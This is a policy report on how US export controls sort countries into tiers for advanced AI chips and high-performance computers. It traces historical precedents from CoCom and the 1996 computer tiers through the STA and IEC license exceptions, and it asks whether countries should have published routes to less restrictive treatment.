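# Country tiers in export controls on advanced computing, and whether countries should have defined routes to a less restrictive tier

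## How export controls sort countries into tiers

Export controls are laws that restrict what people and companies may send abroad. They cover weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, such as advanced computer chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the chips that train and run the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. It does this mainly to keep China from getting them, but its rules also sort the rest of the world into tiers, which are groups of countries that an export-control rule treats alike. Buyers in some countries can order freely, buyers in others need permission for each shipment, and buyers in a few can expect to be refused.

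Sometimes the controlling government has published conditions and a procedure for moving to a less restrictive tier, which together make a defined route. Often it has published neither, and a country that wants to move has to lobby, bargain or wait. Whether the controlling government should publish a route depends on how that would affect each side's incentives and on how much freedom the government should give up.

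### Why the rules reach beyond China

The stated purposes of the controls are mostly military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers controls on dual-use goods, explained them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The 2022 controls aimed to stop certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from using advanced AI for weapons modeling, battlefield decisions, autonomous systems and mass surveillance. BIS added that better models could help people with little expertise build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks. BIS also had the economic aim of keeping the United States ahead in AI. This aim is partly a reason to allow exports, because BIS accepted that American developers may need large clusters of chips abroad, and that trusted foreign buyers need chips if the benefits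 of AI are to spread.

A rule about China puts countries such as Malaysia and Brazil in tiers because of diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid. BIS cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no control applied. It held that some risk remains even when the buyer is a vetted company in an allied country with strong controls of its own, though the degree varies. A customer in China can also use chips in a foreign data center remotely, without ever possessing them. On this account, a country's tier largely reflects a guess about whether chips sent there will stay there and serve permitted customers.

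### Licenses, and chips from foreign factories

An export license is a government's permission to send particular goods to a particular recipient. The exporter applies, and officials grant the license, attach conditions or refuse. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how three departments share this work in the United States. Commerce, through BIS, handles dual-use goods and less sensitive military items, the State Department handles weapons, and the Treasury handles restrictions that follow from financial sanctions. BIS therefore regulates chips, under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR list controlled items in ten categories, set out in BIS's *Part 738*, with electronics in category 3 and computers in category 4. Each item has a code, and the code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. License requirements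 can also apply when someone ships a chip from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new owner within the same country.

Most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan and may never enter the United States. US export controls apply to them through the foreign direct product rule. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made item can fall under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on such equipment, so the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip.

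Other governments have little comparable to the US tiers. The main multilateral body for dual-use goods, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can add an item to its lists only if every member agrees, including Russia, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years. Its founding document also says that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". As a result, the United States has set country tiers for AI chips largely alone.

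### The country groups

The EAR place countries in lettered groups, which BIS publishes in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

| Country Group | Basis for listing |
|---|---|
| A:1 to A:4 | Membership of four multilateral control regimes, with exceptions |
| A:5 and A:6 | None given in the table's headings |
| B | A long list of countries that get favorable treatment for certain exports |
| D:1 to D:4 | Concern over national security, nuclear, chemical and biological, or missile technology |
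| D:5 | A US arms embargo (China and Russia, for example) |
| E:1 and E:2 | Support for terrorism, or a unilateral US embargo |

The groups overlap. Israel and Taiwan each have entries in both A and D. A country's group usually doesn't determine by itself whether an exporter needs a license. BIS lists license requirements by destination in a separate Commerce Country Chart. According to *Understanding the Difference Between the Various Country Lists in the EAR*, by the training firm Learn Export Compliance, the groups mainly show whether a license exception may apply.

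The chip rules are unusual in using the country groups to impose the license requirement itself. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5 and to Macau, which the chip rules treat like a D:5 country. In November 2026 BIS added five more countries by name. Two of them, Brazil and Singapore, have entries in Group A, so a country can be in a favorable general group and still be in a restrictive tier for chips.

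### What a tier consists of

A tier includes both license requirements and license exceptions, which are standing permissions to export without an individual license under stated conditions. Countries in A:5, for instance, are eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception, which covers some quite sensitive goods.

Where no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a license, and the outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has told its officials to follow. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the application unless the exporter persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its facts, with no stated presumption for or against approval.

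A change in review policy can matter more than a change of country group. From 2022, applications to export the most capable chips to China faced a presumption of denial, which meant a license was "unlikely to be granted", according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips to case-by-case review. Exporters still needed a license, and China stayed in group D:5.

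The United Arab Emirates (UAE) shows the reverse, since it moved to a less restrictive group but gained less than that group normally provides. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the UAE from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, which would normally make the Strategic Trade Authorization exception available for the whole country. But BIS limited the exception to shipments in which the final recipient and every end user are on a new list of approved entities, as Morgan Lewis noted in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

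### Countries, companies and quantities

A rule that appears to rank countries may in practice rank companies, and the chip rules do this most plainly by headquarters. Since November 17, 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the company operates elsewhere. BIS restated this in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The requirement therefore covers a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Ireland, and moving Ireland to a less restrictive tier would not change that.

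BIS can also approve individual companies in advance as validated end users (VEUs), which lets them receive controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In 2024 BIS opened this status to data centers that accept security conditions. For a government in a restrictive tier, getting its largest data-center operator approved may be nearly as good as moving to a less restrictive tier, and much easier.

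Rules can sort by quantity too, and for that BIS needs a unit. Counting chips would be useless when one model can do many times the work of another. The EAR use total processing performance (TPP), which the technical notes to entry 3A090 define as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add calculations, in trillions a second. The 2 is there because each calculation contains two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' data sheets generally count both already, so one can take the advertised number of operations and multiply by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each value. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, leaving aside a shortcut that skips zeros:

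1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or roughly 15,800 TPP

The H100 does about half as many operations on 16-bit values as on 8-bit values, but each value is twice as long, so the score is almost the same. The score includes bit length so that a chip's rating doesn't depend on which format its maker chose to advertise. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS set the main threshold for a single chip at 4,800 TPP, less than a third of the H100's score.

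TPP can also be added across chips, which lets BIS set a limit for a data center, a company or, as in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a whole country. License applicants add up the TPP of every chip in a shipment, according to the EAR text that CustomsMobile reprints. The November 2026 rule on remote access has a threshold of 12 million TPP, which the law firm Morrison Foerster discusses in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is equivalent to about 758 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

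A fixed cap on total processing performance (TPP) quickly becomes outdated. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-center chips had doubled every 1.43 years. If that pace holds, the same TPP cap will allow half as many of the newest chips after about seventeen months. A country under a fixed cap can therefore fall behind the frontier even if it stays in the same tier.

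### Four ways for a country's status to change

A government can publish criteria and move any country that meets them to a less restrictive tier. Country Groups A:1 to A:4 in the EAR come closest to this because they follow membership of the export control regimes. BIS has still kept some discretion over these groups. It omits Malta, Russia and Ukraine from its list of Wassenaar members, and China, Russia and Belarus from its list of nuclear suppliers. For A:5, which gives access to the Strategic Trade Authorization license exception, the published table lists no criteria for membership.

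Status can also change through a negotiated agreement, in which a foreign government offers assurances about export controls, security or other matters in return for better access. The UAE's promotion partly resembled such an agreement. According to the law firm Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026), BIS justified the promotion by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner, its position as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, and its cooperation with Washington from May 2025. Another government could not work out from these reasons what it would have to do to be promoted, and it could not realistically aim to become the region's largest US trading partner.

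A third way is to give an official standing discretion to move countries between tiers, with no published test to apply. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule, lets the Commerce Secretary add countries to its list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also warned in the rule that it might respond to governments that tolerate evasion by "downgrading the country’s status in the U.S. export control regime".

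Finally, the agency can move a country to another group by writing a new rule. In May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) moved Venezuela from Group B to D:1 and also added it to D:2, D:3 and D:4. The change took effect on the day of publication.

These ways overlap in practice. The UAE's change grew out of a relationship between two governments and entered the EAR as a new rule, and most changes in the American system end up as some kind of amendment. The cases differ in whether the government had committed beforehand to what would trigger the amendment.

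### What to ask of each case

Five questions clarify how countries can move between tiers: which countries may move, on what conditions, who decides, how long it takes, and whether a country can also move down.

Cambodia's exit from D:5 looks almost automatic. D:5 follows the State Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo, so a country can leave if its embargo ends, and a new embargo would put it back. The White House announced the end of Cambodia's embargo on October 26, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) amended the EAR with effect from February 3, 2026, a hundred days later. The delay mattered less because the State Department's list prevails wherever the two differ, and BIS had no real decision to make. But a country that wants to leave D:5 would need to know how to get its embargo lifted, and the link between the lists doesn't cover that. Cambodia also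 still has an entry elsewhere in Group D, so it has not left the groups of concern altogether.

It can be hard to tell who decides what a rule says, even when it is clear which agency issued it. BIS, part of the Commerce Department, issued the November 2026 rule, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing it. A foreign government that had spent months winning over Commerce officials may not have reached the people who decided what the rule said.

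US law does not settle how far BIS should bind itself. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which BIS cited when it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely", and for "the flexibility to be adapted" as circumstances change. A written route to a less restrictive tier makes the rules more transparent and predictable, but may make them harder to adapt, depending on how tightly BIS drafts it.

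## Cold War partners and the four computer tiers of the 1990s

The United States ranked friendly and neutral countries by how far it trusted them with advanced technology long before it restricted AI chips. A Cold War law promised countries outside the Western export-control committee roughly the same treatment as members if their own controls were comparable. In 1996 a rule sorted every country into four tiers for computer exports but set no conditions for moving to a less restrictive tier. The earlier law came closer to a defined route, although American officials kept considerable discretion under both.

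### CoCom and the neutral countries

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was an informal group founded in 1949, in which Western governments agreed on what not to export to the Soviet bloc and other communist countries. By 1990 it had 17 members, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study of US export controls. Members decided by consensus, so any one of them could block a change to the list of controlled goods or to the list of "proscribed" countries.

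Countries outside CoCom could undermine its controls by making similar goods themselves or by reselling what they bought from members. *No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) describes how the United States dealt with this in the 1950s. Sweden agreed in October 1950 to stop re-exports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted more, so it limited and delayed sales of strategic materials to Sweden until June 1951, when the two governments reached an unofficial agreement that also discouraged sales of Swedish-made goods. Switzerland at first held its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949–50 level, but accepted a tighter limit in an oral "gentlemen's agreement" after the United States blocked many Swiss purchases. Soviet pressure left Finland and Austria less free to cooperate, but American screening committees in Helsinki and Vienna monitored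 US shipments there.

These arrangements depended on secrecy. The Swiss warned in 1949 that they would have to deny any intention of cooperating if their talks with the Americans became public. A published route would have been little use to such a government, because taking it would have meant openly siding with the West. Jensen-Eriksen thinks the neutral countries cooperated mainly because the United States could retaliate, but also because many of them saw the Soviet Union as a threat.

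### Section 5(k)

By the 1980s, the United States had set out its offer publicly in the Export Administration Act, then its main law on dual-use exports. The act required the government to take "all feasible steps" to reach agreements with countries outside CoCom, according to the National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Under section 5(k), a country whose controls were comparable in practice to those of CoCom members was to receive licensing treatment similar to theirs.

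CoCom had listed five elements of an effective control program, which its members asked other countries to adopt:

- import certificates and delivery verification, in which the buyer's government usually promised that the goods would not go on to a proscribed country;
- control over re-exports of controlled goods from CoCom countries;
- control over exports of the same kinds of goods made at home;
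- cooperation with checks on customers before licensing and after shipment;
- cooperation in enforcement, including the policing of free-trade zones and goods in transit.

It was difficult to get countries to control their own products. In 1987 the National Academies found that the European neutrals had agreed to control selected goods from CoCom countries but mostly not their own. Washington wanted them, in effect, to adopt the whole CoCom list, and none of the agreements came close to that. A CoCom subcommittee had also sorted about 20 non-members by their aims and the quality of their controls. It put Sweden, Switzerland and Austria among neutral countries with some controls, and Singapore among countries that did not share CoCom's objectives and had few or no controls.

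Even so, Singapore received its first 5(k) benefits in October 1987. The Commerce Department figures in *Finding Common Ground* show when each country got its benefits, out of nine that were available in principle:

| Country | First benefit | Latest benefit by late 1990 | Benefits received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | June 1986 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Finland | August 1987 | July 1989 | 8 |
| Austria | December 1987 | March 1988 | 4 |
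| Sweden | July 1987 | July 1987 | 3 |
| Singapore | October 1987 | October 1987 | 2 |

The benefits were mostly general licenses, an older name for what the EAR now call license exceptions. One allowed exports to a cooperating country's government agencies, and another let companies in the country re-export less advanced goods to China without asking the U.S. government for permission. Officials also had to decide license applications faster, within 15 days, or 30 if they needed an extension. The ninth benefit was a new general license for trade among CoCom members. No non-member had it, and the Commerce Department had not yet finalized it.

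Sweden and Singapore had gained less than it appears from the table. The National Academies judged that only a few of the benefits had significant value: the broadest general licenses, the permissions to re-export, and a more generous license for distributors. Neither country had received any of these by late 1990. Austria had one of them and expected to catch up with Finland and Switzerland by the end of the year.

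Officials could grade the benefits in this way because they treated section 5(k) as a bargaining tool. The law read like an entitlement for any country with comparable controls, but US officials promised the benefits in stages as a country made progress on the five elements. South Korea signed a memorandum with Washington in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989. The first two benefits were due in late 1990, and any others would depend on how South Korea carried out the agreement. Staging the benefits gave governments a reason to keep making progress after they had signed, but it also meant that nobody outside Washington could be sure how much progress would bring which benefit.

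The act also directed the president to certify countries whose control programs met standards in the law. Once a country was certified, the United States could not control exports to it, with limited exceptions. By the time of the 1991 study, no administration had certified any country, including CoCom members.

All five countries in the table strengthened their cooperation enough to earn benefits, and four received their first within six months of each other in 1987. But it is hard to tell how much the offer itself achieved, because Washington was also applying pressure at the time. According to an account carried by DefenceTalk, the Pentagon official Richard Perle wanted to deny Finland night-vision sensors for an anti-tank missile unless it joined the American ban on high-technology sales to the Soviets. Finland refused the American terms, according to the same account, but entered an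 arrangement with CoCom in 1987.

The rewards also came only from the United States. Most other CoCom members rarely restricted trade with countries that were not on the proscribed list, so cooperating made no difference to a non-member's trade with them. The 1987 study had anticipated part of this problem. Its panel thought that many non-members would not cooperate without inducements, and that a country might profit by staying outside as an "island of unrestricted trading activity". The panel thought only strict controls on exports to that country could prevent this. Such controls would have required all the members to act together.

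### Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia after 1990

Section 5(k) was for countries that CoCom did not target. The list of countries it did target had barely changed since 1949, and those countries had almost no way off it. China was the one notable exception. In 1985 the United States persuaded the other members to let China buy somewhat more advanced goods without a CoCom review. Such a gain could easily be reversed. After the Tiananmen Square killings in June 1989, the US government tightened licensing for China again by executive directive.

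After communist rule ended in Eastern Europe, CoCom made a more explicit offer. In June 1990 it agreed to give Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland special treatment in limited areas, and eventually to extend broader special treatment to countries that posed a lesser strategic threat and had adopted suitable safeguards for controlled technology. A government could set up safeguards by itself, but CoCom's members judged whether it posed a lesser threat, based partly on its ties with Moscow. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative Washington think tank, argued for similar conditions: the new democracies should leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and strict rules should stop them from passing technology to the Soviet Union.

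CoCom dissolved on March 31, 1994 (Bureau of Export Administration, 1994). By January 1996, US exporters could support license applications with Czech, Hungarian, Polish and Slovak import certificates, so these governments had put at least the first of CoCom's five elements in place. A rule then placed all four countries in the second of the new computer tiers, ahead of most of the former Soviet bloc. Their safeguards probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the same rule accepted import certificates from Bulgaria and Romania and put both in the third tier with Russia and China.

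### The four tiers of 1996

The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), the predecessor of BIS, set out the new tiers in *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The rule carried out a decision that President Clinton had announced in October 1995. BXA wanted to match the controls to each destination's risk and to stop restricting machines that foreign buyers could easily get elsewhere.

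BXA rated computers by their composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, which BIS now uses for chips, this figure was calculated rather than measured in a test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, pointed out in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher MTOPS figure indicated more raw speed but not how well a machine would perform a particular task.

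| Tier | Main countries | What exporters could ship without an individual license | Policy on license applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Turkey, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Any computer | None needed |
| 2 | Most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia; South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong; Hungary, Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Slovenia | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Generally approve |
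| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, Vietnam, the Middle East (including Israel), the former Soviet Union, the rest of Eastern Europe | Up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; up to 2,000 MTOPS for military users and for weapons of mass destruction or missile programs | Generally approve for civilian users; case by case for the others |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | Below 6 MTOPS for Sudan and Syria; nothing for the others, with narrow exceptions | Generally deny |

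BXA based the limits for Tiers 2 and 3 on two judgments. It expected computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be widely available on the world market within two years, and it had found a significant number of strategic uses for machines at or above 10,000 MTOPS. A buyer in Tier 2 could therefore freely import almost anything that BXA did not regard as strategic, and could expect approval for the rest.

BXA published criteria for reviewing sales to military users in Tier 3. Officials were to consider the importing country's relationships with countries of concern, its involvement in weapons proliferation, and the buyer's own activities. These criteria applied to individual licenses, and BXA set none for placing a country in a tier or moving it out. The lists also had at least one obvious error, since BXA put Laos in both Tier 2 and Tier 3.

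Buyers in a restrictive tier could still get powerful computers if they accepted enough supervision. BXA listed 36 safeguard conditions that it might attach to a license, including round-the-clock security, daily inspection of usage logs, quarterly audits by an independent consultant, and a ban on access by citizens of Tier 4 countries. Remote terminals and connections to outside networks generally needed prior permission. The importing country's export-control authority had to certify the buyer's safeguard plan and promise to tell the US government of any evidence that might affect it. These requirements resemble the government assurances and data-center conditions in today's chip rules, but they applied to one computer at a time and did not change the country's tier.

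### Congress adds a waiting period

Tier 3 set separate limits for civilian and military buyers, so exporters had to determine who their customers were. License applications for high-performance computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, and approvals from 395 to 42, according to GAO. In 1997 companies exported several such computers without a license to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and to a military user in China. Congress then intervened, as the GAO review *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* describes.

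The National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998, which became law in November 1997, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Commerce had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and to the arms control agency. If any of them objected in writing within ten days, the exporter needed a license. Commerce also had to check on every such computer after delivery. Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces the relevant sections.

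The act let the president remove countries from Tier 3 but set no conditions for them to meet. He had to consult the relevant departments and send Congress a report justifying the removal, which took effect 120 days later. The act did not say what would count as a justification. The report had to be unclassified, so other governments could in principle learn why a country had been removed, although it could have a classified supplement.

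Congress barred the president from removing certain countries from the tier. He could not remove nuclear-weapon states outside NATO, which meant Russia and China. He also could not remove countries that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and were listed in Annex 2 of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which names the countries that must ratify that treaty before it enters into force. This second rule covered India, Israel and Pakistan. They could lift the bar by signing the NPT, but that meant promising to give up nuclear weapons, a far greater concession than access to better computers could justify.

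Adding a country to the Tier 3 list was easier than removing one, because the president had to hold the same consultations but there was no waiting period. Cambodia was in Tier 2 in January 1996 and in Tier 3 by October 2000.

### Who moved up

Promotions began in the summer of 1999, and most came in the following 18 months.

| Effective date | Countries | Move |
|---|---|---|
| August 3, 1999 | Brazil, Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
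| June 15, 2000 | Romania | Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
| October 13, 2000 | Argentina | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| December 28, 2000 | Estonia | Tier 3 to Tier 2 |
| January 19, 2001 | All remaining Tier 2 countries | Tier 2 to Tier 1 |
| May 19, 2001 | Lithuania | Tier 3 to Tier 1 |

The first of these changes appeared in the Federal Register (1999), and Romania's promotion appeared in the Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). The statutory wait explains why some changes took effect later than they were announced. For example, Clinton told Congress on August 30, 2000 that he intended to remove Estonia from Tier 3, and Estonia moved exactly 120 days later. Argentina had no wait because it was only leaving Tier 2.

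NATO membership probably explains three of the four promotions in 1999. The Arms Control Association described Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic as new NATO members when it reported the change. Slovakia had been part of the same country as the Czech Republic until 1993 and started in the same tier, and US exporters could use its import certificates too. But it had not joined NATO, and it stayed in Tier 2 until BXA abolished the tier. NATO membership doesn't explain the cases of Brazil, Argentina, Romania and Estonia, which were also outside the alliance.

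The Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) gave little explanation of why it moved particular countries to a less restrictive tier. Its *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), the October rule, attributed the changes as a whole to a review with the national security community and industry, and gave no particular reason for choosing Argentina or Estonia. For Lithuania, Clinton's *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on Actions Concerning Digital Computer Exports* (2001) referred Congress to an attached report for the rationale. Neither the October rule nor the one that moved Lithuania explained why Estonia and Lithuania were leaving Tier 3 while Latvia stayed, and neither tied a promotion to anything the country had done about its own export controls.

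In 1999 the US government promised to review the controls every six months, and Clinton (1999) told Congress that more countries were likely to move from Tier 2 to Tier 1. A country left in Tier 2 could therefore expect another decision soon, even if it did not know how to influence the outcome.

### Faster computers and higher limits

The six-monthly reviews were mainly about performance. In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) wanted controls that would last 18 to 24 months, but the first major increase came only after three and a half years. By then the White House regarded computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS as too widely available to control. Clinton doubled the Tier 2 limit to 20,000 MTOPS in 1999 and asked whether it would need to reach 32,000 to 36,000 within six months. BXA raised it to 33,000 in March 2000.

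| Rule | Tier 2 limit (MTOPS) | Tier 3, civilian | Tier 3, military |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 10,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| March 2000 | 33,000 | 20,000 | 6,500, rising to 12,500 in August |
| October 2000 | 45,000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | Tier abolished | 85,000 | 85,000 |

The civilian limit in Tier 3 rose about twelvefold in five years, equivalent to doubling every 17 months. That is close to the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for Nvidia's data-center chips. At that pace, any fixed limit would have become obsolete just as quickly.

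The increases in the limits could help buyers more than a move to a less restrictive tier. In January 2001 a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could import a computer of up to 85,000 MTOPS without an individual license, almost twice the limit that had applied in Tier 2 a few weeks earlier. Estonia had waited 120 days to reach Tier 2 and spent 22 days there before BXA abolished the tier.

Congress's waiting periods made it hard to keep the controls up to date. The 1998 act originally made the president wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before raising the performance level at which exporters had to give advance notice. In October 2000 Congress cut this to 60 days, but it kept the 120-day wait for removing a country from Tier 3. The wait to relax the notice requirement for all of Tier 3 was now half as long as the wait to remove one country from it. Even with the shorter wait, the threshold of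 28,000 MTOPS took effect on February 26, 2001 and was raised to 85,000 on March 20.

### What GAO found

The government based its 1996 decision on a Stanford University study. GAO found in 1998 that the study lacked evidence for its main conclusion, that high-performance computers were uncontrollable, and had not assessed how countries of concern might use the machines for military purposes. GAO's *Export Controls* review of 2000 found that the executive branch had still not clearly stated which security interests it was protecting at each performance level, and GAO could not assess the justification for the limits set in July 1999.

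This matters for country tiers as well as for performance limits, because a government that has not worked out which uses of a computer it fears will struggle to tell another country what assurances would be enough. That uncertainty, as much as a wish to keep discretion, may explain why the tiers had no criteria for promotion.

GAO's *Export Controls* report of December 2000 called the system ineffective because it controlled individual machines, while a country of concern could link many uncontrolled computers to exceed the performance limits. This was a stronger argument for reform than the one GAO had criticized in 1998, because it didn't depend on whether foreign companies sold comparable high-end machines. It also counted against the tiers themselves, since a Tier 3 buyer could get around the limit of 28,000 MTOPS per machine by importing several smaller machines and connecting them.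 GAO later wrote that it had also found MTOPS to be an "outdated and invalid" measure.

### How the tiers were simplified

BXA removed the distinction between civilian and military limits in October 2000. The distinction was based on a judgment that eight-processor computers were harder to obtain or assemble than four-processor ones. Agencies no longer believed this, because processors, circuit boards and operating systems had improved and were available worldwide. Exports for nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programs still needed a license.

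Three months later, on the last full day of the Clinton administration, the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) published *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001), which merged Tier 2 into Tier 1. BXA cited rapid advances in computing and explained that the Tier 2 countries "do not pose proliferation or security threats to the United States". The merger put roughly a hundred countries and territories, including Somalia and Burma, on the same terms as Britain and Japan, and BXA required nothing of them in return.

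The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2002) made further changes that President George W. Bush had announced that January. A later update let exporters send computers of up to 190,000 MTOPS without a license to any country not under embargo or sanctions, which removed much of what still separated Tier 3 from Tier 1. The procedure for leaving Tier 3 was still in place in June 2017, when President Trump delegated preparation of the reports to Congress to the Commerce Secretary. In August 2018 Congress repealed section 5 of the Export Administration Act, including the promise in section 5(k).

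## Lists a country can join by meeting stated conditions

American officials and legislators have repeatedly returned to the idea behind section 5(k), that countries with comparable export controls should get easier access to American technology. The lists they have built since 2011 mostly cover goods other than AI chips, such as quantum computers, chip-making machines and weapons. But these lists are the closest recent US law has come to a defined route, because some of them set published conditions that a foreign government can try to meet.

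### Strategic Trade Authorization

The oldest of these lists, the countries eligible for the Strategic Trade Authorization exception (STA), has no stated conditions for joining. BIS created STA in June 2011 to reduce licensing for destinations where it saw little risk of misuse, and projected that it would replace more than 3,000 licenses a year. An exporter who uses STA must tell the buyer how the goods are classified, obtain a statement in which the buyer accepts limits on resale, and record which statement covers each shipment. BIS designed these requirements to keep the goods within the eligible countries.

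BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011) gave 36 countries, most of them European, a broad version of STA that covers goods controlled for several reasons. Albania, Hong Kong, India, Israel, Malta, Singapore, South Africa and Taiwan got a narrow version that covers only goods controlled solely for national security, except the most sensitive of those. The two lists became Country Groups A:5 and A:6.

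The difference matters to exporters. One company told BIS that it held about 100 licenses for a type of equipment it sold mainly to Taiwan, Singapore, China and Israel, and that the license requirement was losing it business. STA didn't help because BIS controls that equipment to limit the spread of chemical and biological weapons, and the narrow version doesn't cover items controlled for that reason.

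BIS's 2010 proposal offered the narrow version of STA to 127 destinations, but the final rule cut that number to eight. When commenters asked about the limits on certain countries, BIS said it had set the lists "for foreign policy reasons". It also declined to create a special process for proposing changes, though anyone could petition for an amendment, as with any other rule. BIS set no conditions that would qualify a country, so it judged each one after consulting other departments and could refuse any of them.

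Outsiders inferred a membership test for A:5 that BIS never strictly applied. The Hindu reported that the list had traditionally been open only to members of all four multilateral control regimes: the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Missile Technology Control Regime, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were on A:5 from the start without belonging to the missile regime. South Africa also belonged to three of the four, missing only the Australia Group, and BIS put it on the less favorable list.

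### India's promotion in 2018

India moved from A:6 to A:5 on August 3, 2018, and became the 37th country in the group. It had joined the missile regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017 and the Australia Group in January 2018. It was still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which admits members by consensus, and China opposed its entry on the grounds that India had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Not having signed the treaty had also kept India in Tier 3 of the computer controls. A test that required membership in all four regimes would therefore have blocked India again, and India could not have passed it by improving its export controls.

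In *U.S.-India Major Defense Partners* (2018), BIS added India to A:1 because India had joined Wassenaar, and lifted a related license requirement. In a separate change, it moved India to A:5, which has no comparable criterion. BIS justified that move by India's membership of three regimes and its status as a Major Defense Partner, which the two governments had announced in a joint statement in June 2016. That status has no published test either, but BIS cited it again when it promoted the UAE in 2026.

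The memberships probably did matter, since India joined three regimes in 19 months and BIS promoted it about six months after the last. But Washington had supported India's applications, and BIS presented the promotion as part of a series of reforms that would "ultimately facilitate India's full membership" in all four regimes, so it granted the benefit partly to help India meet the supposed condition. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2018) reported that Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave a commercial reason when he announced the change, saying that American companies would be able to sell a much wider range of products to Indian high-technology and military customers.

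On balance, India's promotion looks like a political decision that its regime memberships made easier to defend. South Africa's three memberships had not been enough in 2011, and a government without American backing could not have counted on the same treatment as India. The promotion also didn't settle India's place in later rules, since the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 left it outside the top tier.

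### Implemented Export Controls

BIS came much closer to a defined route in September 2024. It had done something similar after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, exempting countries from parts of its new Russia controls if they had committed to "substantially similar" controls of their own. BIS's list of these countries shows whether each exemption is full or partial.

The 2024 version covers certain quantum computers, chip-making equipment, technology for making advanced chips, and metal 3D-printing equipment. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had not agreed to control these items, so the United States and several partners agreed on technical definitions and put them into their national laws. BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) imposed a license requirement on the items for every destination and created License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) for countries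 that had adopted equivalent controls.

To qualify, a country must have "implemented equivalent technical parameters for these items" that "substantially align" with the American ones. The test applies item by item. Spain, for example, qualified for quantum computers but not for the related software. A government can compare its own control list with the American list and close the gaps without becoming a defense partner or joining another regime.

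BIS's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024) shows how the list grew in its first three months:

| Date in 2024 | Countries added | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
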